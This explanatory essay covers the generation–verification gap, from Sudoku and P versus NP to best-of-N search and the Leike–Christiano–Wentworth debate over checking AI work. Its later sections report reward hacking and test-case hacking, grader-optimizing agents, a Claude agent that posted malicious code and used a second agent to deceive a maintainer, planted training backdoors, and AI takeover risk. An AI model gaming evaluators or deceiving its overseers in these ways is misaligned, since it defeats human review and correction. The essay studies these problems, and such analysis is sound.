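# The generation–verification gap and the pull toward systems that search against an evaluator

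## Producing an answer and checking one

The generation–verification gap is how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. Computer scientists have studied a version of it for about 55 years, mostly for mathematical problems. It now matters to AI developers because a language model can write a hundred candidate answers to a question for little money, and a developer with a cheap, reliable way to check them can keep only the good ones.

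A *generator* is anything that produces candidate answers, such as a person, a language model or a search procedure. An *evaluator* is anything that scores or accepts candidates, such as a suite of software tests, a program that checks proofs, a trained model or a human judge. A *verifier* is an evaluator that only accepts or rejects.

Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the gap with a Sudoku. Finding the solution can be painstaking, while checking a completed grid takes seconds. The checker only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and doesn't need to know how the solver found the solution.

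Factoring is the formal counterpart. Someone looking for two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could try the primes in order, and would fail 22 times before reaching 83, which goes in 97 times. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, considers the product of two primes of 1,000 digits each. A computer can check a proposed factorization in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible. Much of internet security depends on this difference.

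How hard it is to factor a large number depends on the best known method, which changes over time. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor a challenge number of 896 bits, about 270 decimal digits. Ordinary computers still could not factor numbers of 2,048 bits, a common size for real encryption keys. The gap for a given problem can therefore shrink because producing an answer gets easier, while checking one takes as much work as before.

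### Cheaper to check, or more accurate

People use "generation–verification gap" for two different quantities. The first is how much less time, computation or money it takes to check an answer than to produce one. The second is a difference in accuracy, which needs a more careful definition.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, define it as follows. Let a model answer every question in a test set once, and record how often it is right. Then let it write n answers to each question, and let some selection rule, which may be the model's own judgment, pick one of the n. The accuracy gap is

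accuracy gap = (chance that the answer selected from n is correct) − (chance that a single answer is correct)

and it exists when the difference is positive. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, replace "correct" with a quality score between 0 and 1, so that the same subtraction works for short stories. An earlier and more general version comes from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. They reweight all the answers a model might give according to an evaluator's scores, and compare the average quality after reweighting with the average before. Throwing away every answer below some threshold is a special case.

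The two gaps need not occur together. Suppose a model has probability p of being right on each independent try, and a perfect verifier picks a right answer whenever there is one. Selection then fails only when all n tries are wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3 and five tries, that is 83%, an accuracy gap of 53 points. If the task is to factor Cook's 2,000-digit product, checking is about as easy as it ever gets, but p is effectively zero, and so is the accuracy gap, even with five million tries. The accuracy gap is also small when the generator is already very accurate. As Song and colleagues note, a generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point from selection, however easy the checking is. They therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. Going from 99% to 99.5% is a gain of half a point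 and a relative gap of one half.

The reverse case is a bookkeeper adding a long column of figures. She gets the right total 80% of the time, and her mistakes are scattered, so two wrong totals never agree. Her only check is to add the column again. She adds it three times and takes the total that comes up at least twice, or picks one at random if all three differ. She is now right about 93% of the time. That is an accuracy gap of 13 points, even though each check takes as much work as the original addition. Taking the most common answer is called majority voting, and Shafayat and colleagues use it as their selection rule.

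Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measure accuracy by comparing a model's answers to questions like "What is the capital of France?" with its answers to questions like "Is Paris the capital of France?" Each question takes a single query, so the two need about the same amount of compute. But the first has thousands of possible answers and the second has only two, and a model that knows nothing gets half the yes-or-no questions right when half the proposed answers are wrong. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a checker that always gives whichever verdict is more often correct. If only one proposed answer in ten is wrong, that checker scores 90%, so a model has to score higher than that to be credited with any knowledge.

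A check that takes little computation is not always informative. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers to two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly every method of self-checking failed to help the smallest models, including Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters and Llama-2 with seven billion, even though they got some of the problems right. One method, which takes very little computation, shows the model an answer and reads off the probability it assigns to the word "Correct". This method also failed for some mid-sized models. All these models are weak by current standards, so the result doesn't indicate how today's models would perform.

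### NP, and what P versus NP leaves out

The mathematical theory concerns the gap between the computation needed to find an answer and the computation needed to check one. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed list by looking up 44,850 pairs. Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300, and there are far too many groups to try.

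"Is there such a group?" belongs to a class of problems called NP. These are yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is the list of names. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length of the proof and the time to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential functions such as 2ⁿ grow much faster. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

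The definition covers only "yes" answers. If Facebook contains no such group, there is no list of names to show a sceptic. Cook makes the same point about problems in general, asking how anyone knows they have looked hard enough. Some kinds of problem, such as linear programming, have certificates that prove no solution exists, but for many others nobody has found a short one.

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve, without being given a proof, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Everything in P is also in NP, since one way to check an answer is to solve the problem again. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse also holds, so that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, without searching through all the candidates. A fast method for any one of tens of thousands of known problems, including Fortnow's friends,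 three-coloring a map and finding a shortest tour of a list of cities, would give a fast method for all of them.

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that search is sometimes unavoidable. Nobody had proved it as of early December 2026, and Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, and Basu and Sabin report that he wrote a day later that a proof felt close. His confidence had changed twice that autumn. It fell from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula of n variables takes time 2 to the power cn, for some fixed c above zero. The new method, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The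 Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is faster than that but still far slower than any fixed power of n. Aaronson's confidence rose again when the two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this result leaves the original question open because the circuits it covers only add and multiply, and may be much weaker than computers in general.

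Would a proof that P ≠ NP show that checking is easier than producing in ordinary work? Not by itself, for two reasons.

The theory concerns worst cases. P ≠ NP means that every fast method fails on some inputs, but those may be inputs nobody cares about. Fortnow allows that even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks could do fine on the problems people actually have, and that even if P = NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use. Mathematics is an example. If P = NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow observes that AI models now find proofs of important theorems without relying on P = NP, and admits that he had failed to imagine this a few years earlier.

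The other is that the theory needs a well-posed problem, with a fixed test that settles whether an answer is right. "Is there a tour of these cities shorter than 1,000 kilometers?" has one. "Is this a good plan for the company?" does not, and P versus NP has no bearing on it. Davidson and colleagues accordingly separate computational gaps from factual ones, such as the capital of France, and from aesthetic ones, such as recognizing great prose without being able to write it. They trace only the computational kind to P versus NP. (They also write that producing is "provably harder" for many such problems. For problems in NP, that is more than anyone has proved.)

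### Turning a checker into a generator

Given enough time, any verifier can be used as a generator by running it on each possible answer in turn and outputting the first one it accepts. If the verifier makes no mistakes and a right answer is among the candidates, this procedure finds one. Computer scientists call it generate-and-test.

In principle, anyone who can check an answer can also produce one by searching, but the search may take too long. A Sudoku with 30 digits given has 51 blanks, which can be filled in 9⁵¹ ways, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸. A computer testing a billion grids a second would need around 10²² times the age of the universe to try them all. A human solver notices that a 7 cannot go in a particular cell and so rules out an enormous number of grids at once. A skilled generator also shortens the search, by proposing good candidates early. If each try succeeds with probability p,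 the search takes 1/p tries on average, so a model that raises p from one in a billion to one in a hundred reduces the average from a billion tries to a hundred, with the same verifier.

An *evaluator-plus-search design* is a system built on this idea. To repair a faulty program, for example, it might work like this:

1. A language model reads the program and the bug report.
2. The model writes 50 different repairs. Its sampling must include some randomness, because 50 identical repairs would leave nothing to choose between.
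3. The evaluator, here a suite of tests, runs on each repair and records how many tests pass.
4. The system keeps the repairs with the highest scores and discards the others.
5. It submits the best one, or gives the best few back to the model as starting points for another round.

Without the second round, this is *best-of-N selection*: draw N candidates and submit the one the evaluator prefers. Motwani and colleagues tried it on short fiction, using the same model as writer and evaluator. The model wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every pair, and selected the story that won most often. At N = 16 that would take 120 comparisons, so checking added substantial computation. GPT-5.2, as an outside judge, preferred the selected stories to single drafts more than half the time from N = 2 onward, and the advantage grew with N. It was also larger for a model of eight billion parameters than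 for one of four billion. The result depends on treating GPT-5.2's preferences as the standard of quality, and fiction has no answer key to check them against.

### What an evaluator can be for

In best-of-N selection, the evaluator chooses among the model's outputs at run time, and the model does not change. Every request takes extra compute to generate more outputs and check them.

An evaluator can also supply the reward in training. The model writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer then does most of the search once, during training. Shafayat and colleagues trained a mathematics model this way without using any correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the most common one and 0 if it did not. On two of three training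 sets, the model's peak performance was about the same as that of a model trained on the correct answers. On the third, longer training made its solutions agree on wrong answers.

Finally, an agent may aim for the evaluator's approval itself. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term *grader-optimizer* for an agent whose main or only aim is a high score from an evaluator. Suppose two builders face an inspection, and one wants the house to stand and uses the inspector's report to find what he has missed, while the other wants the inspector's signature. They usually do the same work, but if plaster would hide a cracked beam, only the second has a reason to apply it. Training with an evaluator's scores shapes an agent's behavior but does not determine which aim it acquires. The agent may end up pursuing good work, high scores or something else that went along with both during training.

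People disagree about how widely checking an answer is easier than producing one. Sudoku and factoring have exact rules for what counts as right, but a legal strategy or a research plan does not, and it is disputed whether a judge can tell a good one from a bad one with much less effort than it takes to write one. People also disagree about how competition between AI developers will affect the use of whatever gap exists. If searching hard against an evaluator produces more useful work per dollar, developers who hold back will fall behind those who don't, even where the search is strong enough to find and exploit the evaluator's mistakes. But if much of that search goes into fooling the evaluator, it wastes money, and the same competition should favor agents that use evaluators without making a high score their goal.

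## The case that checking is easier across most work

Jan Leike and Paul Christiano have each led research at OpenAI on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. Both have argued that checking is easier than producing in almost every kind of work. Leike makes the longer argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), where he calls this "a very general principle" and looks for it in formal problems, games, consumer products, jobs and academic research. His argument requires only that checking be easier than doing the work, so checking can still be hard.

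### Problems, games, products and jobs

For formal problems, Leike relies on the common belief that P ≠ NP. He adds that checking has been easier in practice, at least with the methods known so far for tasks such as finding proofs and satisfying logical formulas. Few people would dispute this, but most jobs lack the fixed test that such problems have.

Leike argues that popular games are easier to evaluate than to play well because they need an audience. Most spectators must be able to tell who is ahead and who is playing well, or they would stop watching, and playing must be hard enough for the best players to stand out. A soccer fan can read the scoreboard and see which half the ball is in, and a StarCraft viewer can compare the players' armies and economies, though Leike allows that judging a chess position can be difficult. Popular games are therefore a biased sample, because they were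 selected for being easy to follow in a way that legal work and drug development were not.

Consumer products are closer to ordinary work. Comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one, and Leike thinks this is true of vague qualities, such as how nice a phone is to hold, as well as memory and pixel count. Checking fails in his other example, nutritional supplements. Buyers can't measure the active ingredient without expensive laboratory equipment, so they take the pills and see how they feel. Many supplements, he says, lack the benefits or the ingredients that their makers claim. The two examples suggest that competition improves the qualities buyers can check but not the others. Leike doesn't try to measure how much of a product's quality buyers can check.

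An employer can't practically spend as long judging each employee's work as the employee spends doing it. If short evaluations carried no information, promotions and firings would be random, and firms that skipped evaluations should outperform firms that take them seriously. Leike uses this argument to show only that quick checks are somewhat informative, not that they are perfect. But managers learn a good deal from results, such as whether the software crashed or the customer came back, and Leike lists as an open question how much easier checking is than doing the work when such feedback is unavailable.

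### The NeurIPS experiment

Academic research is the case least favorable to his argument and closest to the work he wants to hand over to AI. He grants that evaluating research is "notoriously difficult", that non-experts often decide on funding, and that researchers chase citation counts. His evidence that checking is still easier comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that has sent some submissions to two separate committees. He estimates that writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes 12, based on four reviews of three hours each. Yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. He puts the agreement at 94% for papers rated good enough for a talk or a "spotlight".

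NeurIPS ran this experiment in 2014 and again in 2021. Leike names no year, but his figures fit the second run, which its organizers described first in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) and then at more length in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They picked a tenth of all submissions at random, copied each, and gave the two copies to different reviewers under different chairs, without telling the committees. Of the 882 papers still under consideration when the first reviews went out, the two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203. That is 23% disagreement, which gives Leike's figure of 77% agreement.

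How much agreement would there be if the committees had decided by lottery? If each accepts a share *a* of papers at random, both accept a given paper with probability a², and both reject it with probability (1 − a)². So

agreement by chance = a² + (1 − a)²

If a quarter of papers are accepted, this is 1/16 + 9/16, or 62.5%. The acceptance rate for the duplicated papers in 2021 was 22.7%, which gives 64.9%.

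| Decision | Agreement | Expected by chance | Chance disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, 2014 (166 papers) | 74% | 62.5% | 31% |
| Accept or reject, 2021 (882 papers) | 77% | 65% | 35% |
| The same, without withdrawn papers (764) | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Talk or spotlight, 2021 (882 papers) | 94–95% | 94% | 3–8% |

The third row leaves out 118 of the 882 papers, which authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews and the organizers counted as agreement. Leaving them out may understate agreement, since many were probably clear rejections.

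A committee that rejected every paper unread would also have agreed with a real committee about 77% of the time, because real committees reject 77% of papers. Davidson and colleagues' correction for a checker that always gives the more common verdict applies here too, and it leaves nothing of the 77% figure. But a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that one committee rejected. So 12 hours of reviewing does provide real information about a paper that took 1,000 hours to write, though much less than "77% agreement" suggests.

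The 94% figure means even less. It appears to be the agreement over which papers deserved a talk or a spotlight. Each committee chose only about 3% of papers for these, so nearly all of the agreement was about papers that neither chose. They picked 29 and 25 papers, and only three were on both lists. When one committee rated a paper this highly, the other accepted it in 28 of 54 cases (52%), hardly more than the 49% for accepted papers in general. Leike's wording suggests that the other committee nearly always accepted such papers.

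Leike also calls the committees' agreement "much higher" than that of the people OpenAI paid to rate its models' answers, who agreed with one another 70–80% of the time. If those raters were choosing the better of two answers, they would have agreed 50% of the time by guessing, so they disagreed 40–60% less often than chance. By that measure, the raters agreed more than the NeurIPS committees did.

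The committees in the table could separate weaker papers from stronger ones to some extent, but they could hardly agree on which few were the best. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. This pattern matters for systems that generate many candidates and keep the best.

Some of the disagreement was harmless. When the organizers asked the chairs of disputed papers what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or close prior work that the other had missed. More reviewing time would presumably help with missed flaws, but it might not help with judgments of merit. Co-authors who had written two papers together disagreed about a third of the time on which was better, even though they had spent far longer on those papers than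 any reviewer.

Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, because they can share a fashion or a blind spot. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, reexamined it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and attributed half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective opinion. Among the accepted papers, they found no correlation between those scores and the citations the papers had collected seven years later. Citations are a poor measure of quality too, and Leike rightly limits his conclusion to "the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS". The experiment supports the claim that a weak check of whether reviewers will like a paper takes little effort, but it provides little evidence about whether the paper is true or useful.

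### What cheap checking would make possible

If checking work is easier than doing it, people can delegate it. Suppose a researcher needs 1,000 hours to write a paper and 12 to judge one, and an AI system writes papers of which one in four is good. She then spends 48 hours checking for each good paper, about a twentieth of the time she would need to write one. The AI system can therefore save her time even if it is a worse researcher than she is. But if only one paper in a hundred is good, she spends 1,200 hours checking for each good one, and writing one herself would be faster. These figures also hold only if she judges the papers correctly.

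Alignment research is the work Leike most wants to delegate. In 2022 he was aiming for a system good enough at alignment research to help people make faster progress, not for a complete solution to the alignment problem. In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he described handing over one type of task after another until AI systems did 99% or 99.9% of them. Human researchers would then get perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as much done, and would spend more and more of their time on the tasks they had not yet handed over.

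Cheap checking also matters for training. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It stops working when the raters can no longer tell good answers from bad. Leike's remedy is *recursive reward modeling*, in which AI assistants help with the rating. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, explains it with software:

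1. People rate work that they can judge unaided, such as a report that a particular line of code fails on a particular input. Developers use the ratings to train an assistant that finds bugs.
2. A second model writes an entire code base, which is too much for a person to check alone. The assistant points out suspected bugs, the person confirms or dismisses each one, and the resulting ratings train the second model.
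3. The second model then helps people judge work that is harder still, and so on upward.

At each step, a person with an assistant has to be better at judging the work than a similarly capable model is at doing it. If that holds, people can train systems on tasks they couldn't do themselves. Leike cited some early evidence from an OpenAI experiment, in which people found 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see a model's criticisms, although the task wasn't hard for humans and the model wasn't better than humans at it. He also acknowledged that an assistant may miss bugs, and that the people relying on it may not know which tasks they can trust it on. A model might even detect that its overseers can't check a task, and act without regard for their intentions.

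As Leike acknowledges, none of this shows that alignment research itself is easier to check than to do, but he does offer one direct argument that it is. If checking alignment research were no easier than doing it, a human who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else, because nobody else could tell whether the solution was any good, and every AI developer would have to find its own. Anyone who doubts that people can check an AI system's research should therefore also doubt that human researchers can build on each other's work.

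This is a good argument against the view that human research can be checked but AI research can't. It is weaker evidence that the research can be checked, because the bad outcome it describes may partly be real. In the same post, Leike writes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any conceptual work in their field counts as real progress. Human researchers also have advantages in checking each other's work that wouldn't carry over to an AI author. They know each other's track records, can question an author for months, and can usually assume that the author isn't trying to deceive them.

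### The exceptions Leike grants

Some tasks are easier to do than to check. Anyone can write their own signature quickly, while deciding whether a given squiggle is theirs takes more work. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, and very hard to tell whether some string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Cryptography depends on tasks like this. (It also depends on the opposite kind. When Leike gave these examples in his 2023 talk, someone in the audience pointed out that a digital signature is easy to verify and very hard to forge without the key.)

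Answers that someone has built to fool the checker are more worrying. Leike allows that these may be much harder to evaluate than honest ones, and gives the example of Go programs that play better than any human but lose to simple exploits. In his example from alignment research, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in the model, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick would pass the training code. He still thinks such work might be easier to check than to produce.

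Reviewers usually check code by running it, but they can't do that if they suspect it could break out of its test environment. Leike concedes that it might then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. He cites Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial behavioral property. People can still verify programs that were written to be verifiable, but a hostile author wouldn't write one.

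The hardest exception for Leike's plan is a right answer that comes without evidence. An AI system might reliably sense that a large number is prime and write a program that depends on it. A reviewer could then ask for a statistical test of primality, which people can understand and accept. Other tasks may have no such test. Leike's example is a system that predicts biology so well that it can design a new drug but can't explain why the drug works. Even with AI help, people couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without human trials, and trials would miss side effects that take many years to appear.

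His answer is to throw such work away. If the author can't show that the number is prime, the reviewer rejects the program, whether or not it would have worked. This makes his position stronger than the general principle he starts from, because delegation requires only that enough good answers come in a form people can check, and that people can recognize and refuse the ones that don't.

Rejecting good work is a form of what alignment researchers call an *alignment tax*, the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system safer. Leike argued that automated alignment research could bear a large tax because it doesn't compete in a market. He told Filan that a chatbot would struggle if it were more aligned but much less capable than its rivals. So his argument is much less reassuring about commercial products, whose makers lose customers when they discard good answers.

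### Christiano's version

Christiano (2022) made a stronger claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to end in disaster. Yudkowsky had argued that people couldn't verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. Christiano called this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" and wrote that it didn't fit practical experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

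Christiano gave no examples, and warned that he was stating most of his disagreements without argument. The same list contains his case for delegation. He expected AI systems to become useful for suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes well before they could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time they could double that pace, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, treats ease of verification as the basis for most of Christiano's other views, a reading that several commenters reject. Christiano wrote that the point about verification wasn't part of his central hopes for alignment.

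He thought people can check most research much more easily than they can do it, but he doubted that any fixed evaluator would remain reliable under unlimited search. Among his points of agreement with Yudkowsky, he wrote that probably no one could build a reward function that he would be happy to see an arbitrarily smart AI system maximize as hard as it could. He had more hope for evaluators that grow smarter alongside the system in training.

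### Where both stand now

Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he was more optimistic than ever. Some heavily trained models of 2025 had worried him, including one that "loves hacking test cases", but simple changes to training had made later models behave much better. He didn't repeat the general principle he stated in 2022, and he reported that his team had spent much of 2025 trying to supervise what he calls hard fuzzy tasks (difficult work with no clear standard of success) with little progress. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had correct labels don't benefit from reasoning, so the team's methods couldn't improve the results.

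He acknowledges that automated alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, and suggests starting with the parts where researchers have found something to measure. For example, automated audits can score how well a released model behaves, and simulated attacks can test the safeguards around it. For areas that are harder to measure, he suggests writing a detailed scoring guide, letting the AI researchers optimize against it, and revising it until it is hard to game. If the systems have poor taste in research questions, they could try many ideas, and people could filter the findings and have the interesting ones replicated. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, choosing failures that public benchmarks already measure.

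His position is narrower than it was in 2022, when he based his argument on how most human work goes. He now relies on choosing research problems that have a usable measure, and on people still being able to read and understand what the models write. He expects his team to be able to understand the work of an AI researcher at about human level, because alignment research is their own field. Once models act in ways people can't follow, he writes, researchers would be trying to raise a score on a test they can't inspect and only partly trust, a problem he calls unsolved.

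Christiano has become much more worried. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him on what he meant by a takeover, a world where AI systems "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would have as little effect as one trying to stop the US military. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he is concerned because developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and models are, in Field's wording, learning to game the grading. Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software, during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When the project's maintainer stood in its way, the agent set up a second agent that posed as a user of the software and argued that the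 request was reasonable.

That maintainer was an evaluator, and reviewing code is normally much less work than writing it. The agent got around this advantage by deceiving the maintainer. Leike's 2022 exception for adversarial inputs mostly covered flaws hidden in the work itself, and this case extends it to attacks on the person checking the work.

The warning is consistent with what Christiano wrote in 2022, when he already doubted that any fixed reward would be safe under unlimited optimization, but he now expects trouble sooner. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. In Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is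 that AI systems will find the solution while rapidly improving one another. This would again delegate the work to AI, and someone would have to check the answer when, by his own estimate, people may already have lost control of the systems that wrote it.

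## The case that checking is not easier in general

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that Leike and Christiano generalize from an unrepresentative set of problems. His shortest argument is the post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He writes that people who believe checking is easier often have P ≠ NP in mind, but NP by definition consists of problems whose answers are easy to check. The conjecture therefore supports only the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one for these problems.

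### A program that halts

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever. Anyone can do this by writing a program that prints "hello" and stops. The matching check is to determine whether any given program halts. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this, as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* recounts. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, running forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about that program.

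If a program halts, running it will eventually confirm this. But if a program is still running after a year, the person running it can't tell whether it will ever stop.

One commenter under the post replied that the producer in this example may choose an easy program, while the checker has to cope with every program. Similarly, if the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, it is easy to make a 12-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments and some thought about what "tall" means. A customer doesn't have to judge that pile, though, because he can ask for a taller one. Likewise, if he orders a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one, he can send it back without settling whether arithmetic is consistent.

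A second reply was to ask the producer for a proof. A reader can quickly see that a program with no loops, and no function that calls itself, always halts. A more complicated program can come with an argument that each loop ends, and the customer can reject the program and the argument if the argument is too hard to follow. The same reply answers another commenter's example, the semiprime, which is the product of two primes. Making one takes a single multiplication, but the commenter said a checker given only the product would have to factor it. The producer knows the two primes and can supply them along with the product.

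In the theory of programs, checking is easier once the producer has to supply such arguments. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato conclude in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that someone else supplies.

The third reply is a small theorem: for a fixed yes-or-no problem, with a free choice of what counts as a proof, checking is never harder than producing. Suppose a method A finds a proof of "yes" whenever there is one and otherwise reports failure. We can then count a blank page as the proof, and check it by running A and accepting if A succeeds. Checking now takes exactly as much work as producing. The theorem doesn't apply to the halting example because the producer there picks the program himself, and can pick one he understands, instead of answering a question that someone else has set.

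These replies answer the halting example as an objection to delegating work, but only if the checker can tell which answers are unclear. A checker who wrongly believes he has understood a program won't send it back.

### Claims about every input, and authors who mean to deceive

Wentworth answered that the halting problem is hard for a reason that applies more widely. The checker has to be right about every possible input, and an adversary may be looking for one that the checker gets wrong.

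A function that accepts one 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer that tests a billion of them a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. A critic needs only one input to show that the function sometimes fails, but showing that it never fails requires an argument that covers every input at once, and there may be no short one. NP has the same asymmetry, since it guarantees short evidence only for "yes" answers. One commenter gave the example of confirming that a plan contains no hidden messages, which isn't easy even when the checker can read the plan and there is no message in it.

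The policy of sending back anything unclear works less well against adversaries, because a capable adversary will submit work that looks clear. Leike made an exception for such cases too. Wentworth's example is secure software, which he thinks is easier to write than to verify. The commenter who had proposed the sand pile agreed that this is true of arbitrary software, because an attacker can put all his effort into hiding one flaw, while the defender has to search the whole program.

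But the same commenter thought that people could delegate this difficulty too. A flaw in a program may be extremely hard to find, but it is usually easy to confirm once someone reports it. Even if nobody can follow Alice's reasoning about a vulnerability, she can prove it exists by breaking into the system. AI systems could therefore search for flaws while people check only the reports, provided the AI critics are good enough.

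Another commenter pointed out what this leaves undone. An AI system reports a flaw, the programmers fix it, the system reports another, and so on, but the programmers want to know when the code has no flaws left. How much they learn from a clean review depends on how often the reviewer finds a flaw that is there. Let p be the chance, before the review, that the program has a flaw, and d the chance that the reviewer finds the flaw if there is one. Then

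chance of a flaw after a clean review = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 50% and d is 90%, a clean review brings the chance of a flaw down to 9%. If the author knows how this reviewer works and has hidden the flaw so well that d is only 10%, a clean review brings the chance down only to 47%. The two reviews look the same, so a programmer who doesn't know d can't tell which one he has. Running the same reviewer again won't help if the flaw is of a kind it can't detect.

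How low the chance of missing an error must be depends on how much damage a miss can do. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing an error meant a death sentence, he wrote, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. His critic answered that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation requires only a "meaningful probability of being caught". The critic is right about which task is harder, because a death sentence for errors would make both much harder. But the critic's standard is too weak for a program in which one missed flaw gives an attacker control of the machine. It suits fraud or ordinary papers, where the threat of being caught deters people and an occasional miss does limited damage.

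The critic also asked for an example of a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any proves little. He suggested looking at obfuscated code contests and at juries. He thinks juries' poor record suggests that ordinary people often can't follow a lawyer who correctly points out the hole in an opponent's case. The critic had looked at results from the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone showed them. He added that hard cases should come in degrees. If some flaws take forever to confirm, others should take one, ten or a hundred hours, and people would notice those. Another commenter said that juries may also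 go wrong because courts explain the criteria badly or because jurors ignore them.

The critic has the stronger argument about flaws that someone has already found and can demonstrate. His evidence doesn't cover flaws that nobody has found, and human programmers wrote the contest entries.

### Why easy checks look normal

Many people who think checking is easier rely more on everyday experience than on P ≠ NP. The critic in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* noted that papers are easier to review than to write, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and that users can tell a program is useful without being able to write it. Wentworth accepts that such experiences are common but attributes them to selection. Tasks that are easy to check are the easiest to outsource, and so the most likely to be profitable. A buyer who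 can check the work can hire a stranger and refuse to pay for a bad job. Otherwise, she may do the work herself or go without.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task, of which 200 are easy to check, and that people outsource 90% of those and 10% of the rest. They then outsource 180 kinds that are easy to check and 80 that are hard to check. Someone who looks only at outsourced work would conclude that 69% of tasks are easy to check, when the true share is 20%. These numbers are invented, and Wentworth doesn't estimate the real ones. Leike's example of popular games is a special case of this selection effect, because popular games need spectators who can follow them.

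One of the commenters described how engineers avoid hard checks. Most websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code from which browsers build pages, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless. They offer a restricted format such as Markdown instead. Site owners do let some people write HTML, and they rely partly on code review and partly on the threat of firing or suing anyone who does harm. The commenter suspected that a colleague with bad intentions could get past the review.

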